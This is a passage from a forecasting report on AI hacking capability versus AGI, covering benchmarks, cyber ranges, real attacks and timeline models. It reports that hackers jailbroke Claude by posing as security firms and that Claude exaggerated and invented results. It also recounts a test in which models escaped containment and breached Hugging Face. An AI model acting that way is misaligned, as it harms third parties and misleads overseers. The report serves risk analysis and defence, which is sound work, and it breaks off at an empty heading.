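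Even if hacking and general ability grew at the same rate, the cyber threat and AGI would not necessarily arrive together. Suppose an AI needed a horizon of one working month to reach level 3, and a horizon of one working year across all kinds of work to count as AGI. Going from a month to a year takes about 3.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of 4.2 months, the threat would arrive about 15 months before AGI. If the hacking horizon were always a quarter as long as the general one, hacking would need two extra doublings, and the lead would shrink to about seven months. These thresholds are made up, and measuring growth cannot establish the real ones.

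The two series also overlap, because METR's suite has included hacking tasks, particularly among those that take a person two to four hours. Getting better at hacking therefore also lengthens a model's "software" horizon, which makes the two rates look more alike than they would without those tasks.

### Why the lengths cannot be compared

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours in Lyptus's study. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. This fourfold difference is two doublings, which might seem to put hacking nearly a year behind software engineering.

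But Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The three-hour figure is just as uncertain, since a bigger token budget more than tripled the other leading model's horizon. The human times also came from different groups. METR hired professional software developers, while the most reliable times in Peters's data came from the first teams to solve each puzzle in international competitions. If those teams worked four times as fast as an ordinary professional, that alone would make a model's horizon look a quarter as long.

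Horizons differ even between studies of hacking. The best models in Peters's study had a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, and the best in Lyptus's study had one of three hours about eight months later, 30 times as long. At the growth rate Peters found, a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes in that time. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, the human completion times and the budgets.

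AISI also measures time horizons at a stricter success rate, 80% rather than 50%, which makes them shorter. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.2's 50% horizon was about seven times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's tasks, its 16-minute horizon at 80% would be nearly two hours at 50%.

Some of the gap between hacking and software skills may still be real. Peters points out that one wrong step can make an exploit fail with little clue why, whereas ordinary code usually offers more chances to find and fix a mistake.

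### How far to trust the doubling times

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. If a study's estimates of how long tasks take people are all twice as long as they should be, its horizons are too, but the doubling time stays the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

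If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. Peters's study clearly has this problem, because world-class teams set the times for the hardest puzzles, while the times for easy commands were mostly estimates. Hacking ability may therefore have grown somewhat faster than one doubling every five months.

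Doubling the time horizon might also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

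This may matter for hacking, because the early cyber horizons were in that range. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, a modest improvement could have raised models' horizons from a few minutes to half an hour, and the doubling times would exaggerate how much better the models became. But hacking tasks might have a flat stretch elsewhere, or none at all. The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI, as METR found when it tried the method on tasks about understanding videos.

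The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which are the most relevant to level 3. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. METR (2026) had 31 such tasks in the suite it introduced in January, but had timed people on only five. It also warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index compares each model's combined benchmark score with the trend since early 2025, without using how long tasks take humans. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were therefore probably ahead, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain.

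Much of the jump came from the exploit-writing benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges, and Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is a set of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every program in the set that it was tested on.

The seven months is relative to the trend in hacking itself, so it doesn't measure how far hacking was ahead of general ability. In AISI's calculation from METR's data, adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which suggests the model was not far above the software trend. It may therefore have improved more at hacking than at software engineering, perhaps because of training on security tasks or because so many hacking tests are all-or-nothing. But METR's suite also had few tasks left that were hard enough to show a large improvement.

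The index barely measures how well models find vulnerabilities. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that tested discovery in source code and was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it had to use company reports, whose results reflect both the model's skill and how much the company spent. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but its claim covered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

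The lead maintainer of curl, however, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than the other AI tools that had already scanned the library several times. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have, though AISLE later found more flaws in the library. The maintainer and the company Cloudflare both praised the model's low number of false alarms. Wasting less of a maintainer's time could be a big practical advance even if a model finds nothing that older tools would have missed.

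### Attacks on whole networks

Horizons and indexes mostly measure single steps of an attack. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can link the steps together. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside a network that nobody is defending.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers the first 18 months of results. With a budget of ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack scenario called The Last Ones in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires no skill from an attacker, improved results by up to 59%.

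The best run in that period completed 22 of the 32 steps. An expert would have needed about 6 hours for those steps, out of an estimated 14 for the whole attack, so the last ten steps would take more than half the time. AISI later estimated the whole attack at about 20 hours, so these estimates are rough.

Cooling Tower was harder. The newest models in early 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. A few months later, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. That is a very quick improvement, though two or three models are hardly enough to establish a growth rate.

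AISI published results from a harder range on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

Zero Energy represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route in for the model to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

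The newer model was also cheaper and faster. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The hours are the models' running times, not time horizons, which measure how long a person would need. AISI spent five months building and securing the range, but that isn't the time a human attacker would take to get through it.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that a set-up mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords but effectively started with a foothold. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which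 gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' ability.

Zero Energy is strong evidence for level 2, because the models found and used weaknesses that nobody had planted. It also covers much of level 3, because the models chose every step of a long attack themselves. It does not include defenders who fight back.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, which would be a demanding form of level 2. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support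 the second criterion, which is close to level 3. The definition does not require the attack to go unnoticed.

Tests by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking skills, suggest that GPT-6 Astra is weakest at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a real risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

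This pattern fits the idea that AI improves fastest at tasks where software can check the result. Software can easily check whether an exploit works, but not whether an attacker would stay hidden. One comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and a score of 52% on Irregular's tasks is weak evidence of how likely a model is to evade a particular company's security team. Still, if evasion improves much more slowly than finding and exploiting flaws, the doubling times for those two skills will make level 3 seem closer than it is.

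Better models also let people without training solve harder hacking problems. In a study described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, participants had eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The harder puzzles were very difficult even for those with a technical background. Now people with no security expertise can solve all of them by giving the work to an AI agent. RAND adds that such tests leave out the help that defenders get from AI.

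### General ability in November 2026

METR's latest measurements show even faster growth in software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so growth may have sped up recently, although the change of tasks makes the two horizons hard to compare. In January 2026, Cotra expected the horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

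AISI's estimate of 4.7 months dates from February, before Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models, all of which were much better at hacking than their predecessors. Comparing it with newer software estimates therefore doesn't show that software ability is now improving faster than hacking ability. A fair comparison needs a new cyber estimate based on harder tasks.

METR's horizons also measure software work much better than general ability. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. METR also tried some tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were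 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index, a broader test of paid work, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score is more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier, but a model that falls short of a professional on more than half the projects probably doesn't meet definition 1 of AGI.

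Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from one small, demanding research organisation, so the models may do better in more routine jobs.

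Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons are far too long to describe real work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those based on figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on figures from inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the models' general test scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

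A similar gap probably separates hacking tests from real attacks, but it is harder to measure because attackers don't publish their success rates. If the hacking horizon shrank as much on real networks as the software engineering horizon does in real offices, the two would still be roughly level. The gap for hacking could be larger where defenders fight back and smaller where targets are neglected and undefended.

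Hacking's lead over general ability therefore depends on which general work one compares it with. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-designed network in all 12 attempts but met an employer's standard on none of Epoch AI's tasks. That puts finding and exploiting flaws well ahead of the broad competence that definition 1 requires. Evading detection may be no further along than ordinary office work, though percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable.

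Claude Fable 5.2 could help test whether the judgement useful in office work also helps an attacker avoid being caught. It roughly ties with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks but is much better at Epoch AI's own work. AISI plans to test models from other companies on the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra already solves that range every time, so AISI would have to compare speed and cost, or wait until it has added defenders. If Fable 5.2 did much better than Astra against defenders, that would suggest that this judgement does help attackers.

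## What AI has done in real attacks so far

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do when someone gives it a target and nobody defends the network. Real attacks also depend on who has the model, what they want and how well the victims protect themselves. By December 2026, AI had done most of the technical work in an espionage campaign, broken into an outside company during a badly contained test, and helped criminals and spies attack organisations in many countries.

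### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

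The hackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They tricked Claude by pretending to work for security firms. Claude then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of this work on its own, at times making several requests per second.

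People chose the targets and decided when to go from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator put in about 3–5% of the total time in these examples.

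That doesn't show how much the AI needed the hackers. Some of the approvals may only have kept the hackers in control, and Claude might have managed without them. But the hackers had to check its work, because it often exaggerated and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

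Outside analysts doubted how new the campaign was, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). They thought the hackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the novelty was in coordinating them and using them in such volume. Anthropic describes the tools in much the same way but worries that other groups can get them too.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from one company. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that would let others check its account. It could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed other work by the hackers, which would make the AI's share smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski complain more generally that AI companies promote their models partly by announcing how dangerous they are. But Anthropic also admits that most of the attacks failed and that Claude was often wrong, which would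 be strange to include in an advertisement.

Some accounts of AI attacks overstate the AI's independence. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security says a criminal used Claude to automate "the entire cyberattack process" in a 2025 extortion scheme, but according to Anthropic, people were directing that operation.

The espionage campaign went beyond level 1 because Claude, not people, did the breaking in. It didn't meet level 2, since Claude got into only a few networks and nothing suggests that it found unknown flaws at scale. It also fell short of level 3 because people still approved the main steps. AI therefore doesn't have to reach the levels in order. It can do much of a level 3 operation using known weaknesses before it can reliably find new ones.

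### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and wrongly believed the environment was isolated.

There was no human attacker, and many news reports said the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski think this description shifts the blame away from people. OpenAI had told the models to find complicated routes through a computer system, and they did so with no boundary that reliably stopped them. On this view, much of the near-term danger comes from how companies deploy and contain their models. In August, Meta also said its AI had hacked another company.

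Whoever was to blame, the breach is the clearest real example of level 3 so far, because the models got into a real company's systems without anyone choosing the steps. It was still easier than many criminal operations, because the models didn't have to pick a profitable victim, negotiate a ransom or launder the money.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

A year after the espionage campaign, ordinary criminals were using AI in much the same way. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using harnesses that security professionals had designed to test networks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), these harnesses work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately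 and cost little to run. The most prominent, an open-source tool called ARTEX, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. In one case, an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. The model found a flaw and exploited it within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike's analyst said that even older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, can be powerful hacking tools with a good harness. This supports the first view, that AI can become dangerous at hacking long before it is good at everything else, at least against weakly protected targets.

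The most detailed figures come from Japan, where companies must report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") gives the number of reports the commission received each month.

| 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
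|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's. The 2,094 reports since April were already well above the 1,256 for the whole previous financial year. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once.

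It is hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused. The regulator's figures don't record whether attackers used it, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that AI probably helped with many of the breaches. One attack can also produce many reports, because a supplier and its clients may each file one. On 13 November, an attack on one Japanese supplier led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received between April and mid-October.

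A survey by a Japanese research firm avoids some of this problem by counting cases at the suppliers themselves. Until the summer, companies that provide cloud services to other businesses suffered fewer than ten breaches a month. In November they suffered 52, out of 237 breaches overall. Attackers seem to have become more active, but they also chose targets that gave them many companies' data at once.

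The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI, so the title doesn't imply that the attackers had AI smarter than people. The FBI's critical infrastructure sectors include government and law enforcement. The intrusions it describes go from surveying a network to stealing data, which is far from level 4.

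The FBI's warning shows that the attacks are widespread but gives little idea of how many there were. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or the groups responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still pick the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage. In most of these attacks, AI did much of the breaking in but didn't run the whole operation unsupervised.

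### Novices with an AI agent

RAND had shown in June how little expertise such attacks might soon require. In its earlier study, people with 2025 chatbots struggled with hacking puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how well they did.

RAND's researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models as of April 2026. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

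RAND reasonably infers that novices could now do the same, but it compared people using chatbots with an agent that its own researchers ran. The 2026 models were also better and acted on their own, whereas a chatbot only suggests what to try, and a novice can easily go wrong when following its advice. So we can't tell how much of the improvement came from smarter models and how much from taking the novice out of the work. RAND also didn't compare the agent with the best human hackers.

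In one run, a model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target. This suggests that attackers could use AI to return cheaply to systems whose owners had only partly cleaned up after a break-in, which would make it harder for investigators to work out who had done what.

RAND thinks that such puzzles, which nobody defends, may soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it wants tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. These would cost much more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Without such tests, RAND's results mostly show that novices may soon be able to attack systems whose owners haven't installed the latest security fixes.

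### Whether these attacks are serious

People who call the autumn attacks serious point to how many there were, how quickly they happened and how little skill they took. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The 2025 essay on Schneier on Security had argued that an AI only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to attackers, even if it isn't a better hacker than people.

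The NCSC's account is the best evidence for the other side. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. The tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Woodward and Rogoyski had reached much the same conclusion in August, writing that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but doesn't yet get them into well-maintained systems. The Hugging Face breach is a partial exception, because it involved a previously unknown flaw.

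*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay from Schneier on Security, helps explain how both sides can be right. Skill is knowing how to do something, and ability is being able to get it done. The two went together for most of history, but computers have separated them. "Script kiddies", who attack with programs that other people wrote, have had some ability without the skill for decades, and AI gives that kind of ability to many more people. The NCSC is judging the attacks by the skill they show, which is low, while people who call them an emergency are looking at how many attackers now have the ability.

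Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a year by hand and breaks into five of them. With AI, it attacks 5,000. The AI is less skilled than the gang's own hackers and succeeds 1% of the time instead of 5%, but it still breaks into 50 companies. The gang does ten times the damage, and each of those 50 companies could have kept it out by installing a fix.

One reader of the essay objected that having more unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This is largely true for well-protected companies, but less so for the neglected systems that, as the Ptaceks noted, skilled attackers had never bothered with.

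The essay also argues that people who acquire a skill slowly tend to pick up its ethics along the way, which is one reason so few doctors poison people. If so, people who get the ability without the training will be more likely to misuse it. The argument seems weaker for hacking than for medicine, since many skilled hackers have worked for ransomware gangs.

On a strict reading, the autumn attacks fell just short of level 2, the threshold for "serious" in this report. They had the scale and needed little human help, but level 2 also requires unknown flaws, and most of the flaws they used were familiar. Some were unknown only to the systems' owners, such as a forgotten password or a service that somebody had left open to the internet. But the threshold is at level 2 because below it, the supply of competent human attackers limits the harm, and that limit had clearly started to weaken by autumn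 2026.

### Why capability and harm come apart

A week after saying that the attacks were not novel, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first was about what attackers had done and the second was about what the best models could do.

Attackers who can get in with a stolen password have no reason to spend money searching for an unknown flaw, so the lack of novel attacks is weak evidence that AI couldn't carry them out. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient, and that it is unlikely to change their goals. Even if AI could cause a global catastrophe, years might pass before anyone with access to it wanted to use it that way.

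Most attackers also lack the best models, because developers restrict some of them and build safeguards into others. The attackers behind the autumn rise mostly used cheap open models or bought illegal access to commercial ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model released in July 2026. It never got full control of Chrome's V8 component in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. It did better on an undefended simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. These results contradict the claim in Schneier on Security that open models are just as good. They also suggest that attackers with open models are further behind at writing difficult exploits than at breaking into badly maintained networks. This may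 be another reason so many real attacks used familiar flaws.

Withdrawing a tool does little once people have copies. The website that hosted ARTEX removed it on 8 October. By late November, a scan had found 8,427 copies running openly on the internet, according to ThreatRoundup. About 90% first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so there were fewer attackers than copies.

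Harm can also lag behind AI's discovery of vulnerabilities. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That rise may still come, because attackers can study the fixes to find the flaws and exploit them against anyone who is slow to install the fixes.

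AI's hacking ability can also do damage without an attack, because repairs can cause outages. Johnson reports that recent outages in the US seem to have come partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes later fires dangerous.

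Defenders can catch many of today's AI attacks because the tools try one thing after another in quick succession, which is easy to detect. This limits the harm, but the NCSC warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection. Investigators are also most likely to notice the conspicuous attacks, so stealthier and more skilful ones could be missing from every count.

Even when a victim notices an attack, it may not know whether AI was involved. Anthropic could study the espionage campaign because the hackers used its service. When attackers run a model on their own computers, no company has a record of how they used it. Hackers also increasingly build new software for each attack, according to Johnson, so investigators can't rely on recognising their usual tools. People may therefore blame AI for ordinary break-ins when headlines are alarming, and miss its part in attacks that look like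 the work of a person.

The FBI lists signs of an AI attacker, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly discovered passwords. Japan's regulator could better estimate how much of the rise AI caused if it asked companies to note these signs when they report a breach. But ordinary automated programs can also work fast, and an attacker could hide the signs by telling the AI to slow down.

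## How different AGI timelines change the odds and the length of the gap

People who agree on the odds that AI will become a serious cyber threat before it reaches AGI can still disagree about how long the gap will be. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both be 90% sure that the cyber threat will come first, but the first would expect a lead of months, while the second might expect more than 20 years.

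### The length of the lead

Suppose AI reaches level 3 when its time horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, and AGI when its horizon is 2,000 hours, or one working year. Between the two, the horizon has to become 50 times as long, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 50). The gap is about 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 40 months at METR's 2019 to 2025 doubling time of seven months. Faster progress shortens the gap, but AI still reaches level 3 first.

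These thresholds are made up. If AGI required a horizon ten times as long, it would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the faster rate. But if level 3 required a longer horizon than AGI, AGI would come first. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes a poll of ten participants in a session on AI security. Their answers implied that an AI would need a hacking horizon of about a year, or roughly 3,000 hours, to take control of its own servers in a well-protected data centre. If AGI required 2,000 hours, it would come about two months before a threat of that kind. The requirement is harder than it looks, because Dean counts the hours that a top team of five would need.

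The calculation also assumes that AI's hacking horizon is as long as its general one. The order would reverse if the hacking horizon were less than a fiftieth as long. METR found gaps of about that size in 2025 between writing software and operating ordinary programs. If staying hidden in a network lagged that far behind other skills, level 3 could come last.

Faster AI progress can also put AGI ahead of the threat if part of the work behind an attack takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose AI becomes good enough to run a military cyber weapon two years before AGI, and a government needs 18 months to build and deploy the weapon. The weapon is then ready six months before AGI. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI gains the ability only one year before AGI, but the government still needs 18 months, so the weapon is ready six months after AGI. Short timelines therefore weaken the case that attacks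 will come before AGI more than the case that the ability to carry them out will.

### The odds that the threat comes first

Nobody knows either date in advance, so the odds depend on how uncertain the dates are and whether they move together. As an illustration, let each date follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the cyber threat two years earlier than AGI on average. Give each date a standard deviation of three years, which means there is about a two-thirds chance that it falls within three years of its average. Then

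P(cyber first) = Φ(*m* / *σ*<sub>gap</sub>)

Here *m* is the average gap, *σ*<sub>gap</sub> is its standard deviation, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. If the two dates each have a standard deviation of *σ* and their correlation is *ρ*, then *σ*<sub>gap</sub> = *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)).

If the arrival dates of the cyber threat and AGI are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation (*σ*<sub>gap</sub>) of 4.2 years, and the cyber threat has a 68% chance of coming first. If the dates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 1.9 years and the chance rises to 85%.

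The date when AI becomes a serious cyber threat and the date when it reaches human-level general intelligence are correlated because they share many causes, such as chip supply, better training methods and investment. If an investment slump delays both dates by three years, the gap between them doesn't change. Only a cause that affects one date more than the other, such as a new defence that makes hacking much harder, can change their order. So people can be very unsure when either event will happen and still be fairly sure which will happen first.

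Halving the average gap to one year and the standard deviation of each date to 18 months leaves the ratio *m* / *σ*<sub>gap</sub> unchanged, so at a correlation of 0.8 the odds that the threat comes first are still 85%. But the chance of at least a year between the threat and AGI falls from 70% to 50%.

These inputs are not estimates of the real dates, and a bell curve is the wrong shape once one of the events has happened. For example, if AI has already reached level 2, the cyber threat came first unless AGI arrived earlier. The length of the lead then depends only on when AGI arrives.

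### If AGI needs a breakthrough

Some people think AGI will require a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience. Suppose finding this idea delays AGI by an average of five years, with a standard deviation of three years, and that hacking doesn't need the idea. If the dates of the cyber threat and AGI otherwise have a correlation of 0.8, the cyber threat's average lead over AGI rises from two years to seven, and the odds that it comes first rise from 85% to about 98%.

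That is a reasonable assumption for level 2, since current models already find and exploit flaws. It is less safe for level 3. The commenter under *AGI is Here* thought that weaknesses in long-range planning and continual learning were limiting both hacking and general work. If so, level 3 and AGI would both require a breakthrough in those abilities, and might follow it within months of each other. The lead at level 3 could then be short even if AGI is decades away.

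### If compute growth slows

Training AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute", and companies may not be able to keep increasing it at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

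growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, and their horizons grew with compute at roughly the constant rate the theory predicts. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the growth seemed to level off a little for the largest models.

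OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. With those projections, the formula predicts that AI will reach a one-week horizon at 50% success two years later than on the old trend, and a one-month horizon four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. At 80% success, the delay for a one-month horizon is seven years.

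A slowdown would therefore usually delay AGI more than the cyber threat. In the example with 40 and 2,000 hours, suppose compute growth halves just after AI reaches 40 hours. The doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the lead grows from 20 months to 41. The threat still arrives on the same date, so people get no extra time to prepare for it. A deliberate pause in building more capable models would have much the same effect if it began between the two thresholds.

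But AI has since progressed faster than it did in the years the model covers. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research staff, limits how fast methods improve. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but adding millions of AI researchers could make a large difference. The model excludes what some researchers call a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods so quickly that progress speeds up without more compute.

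### If AI automates AI research

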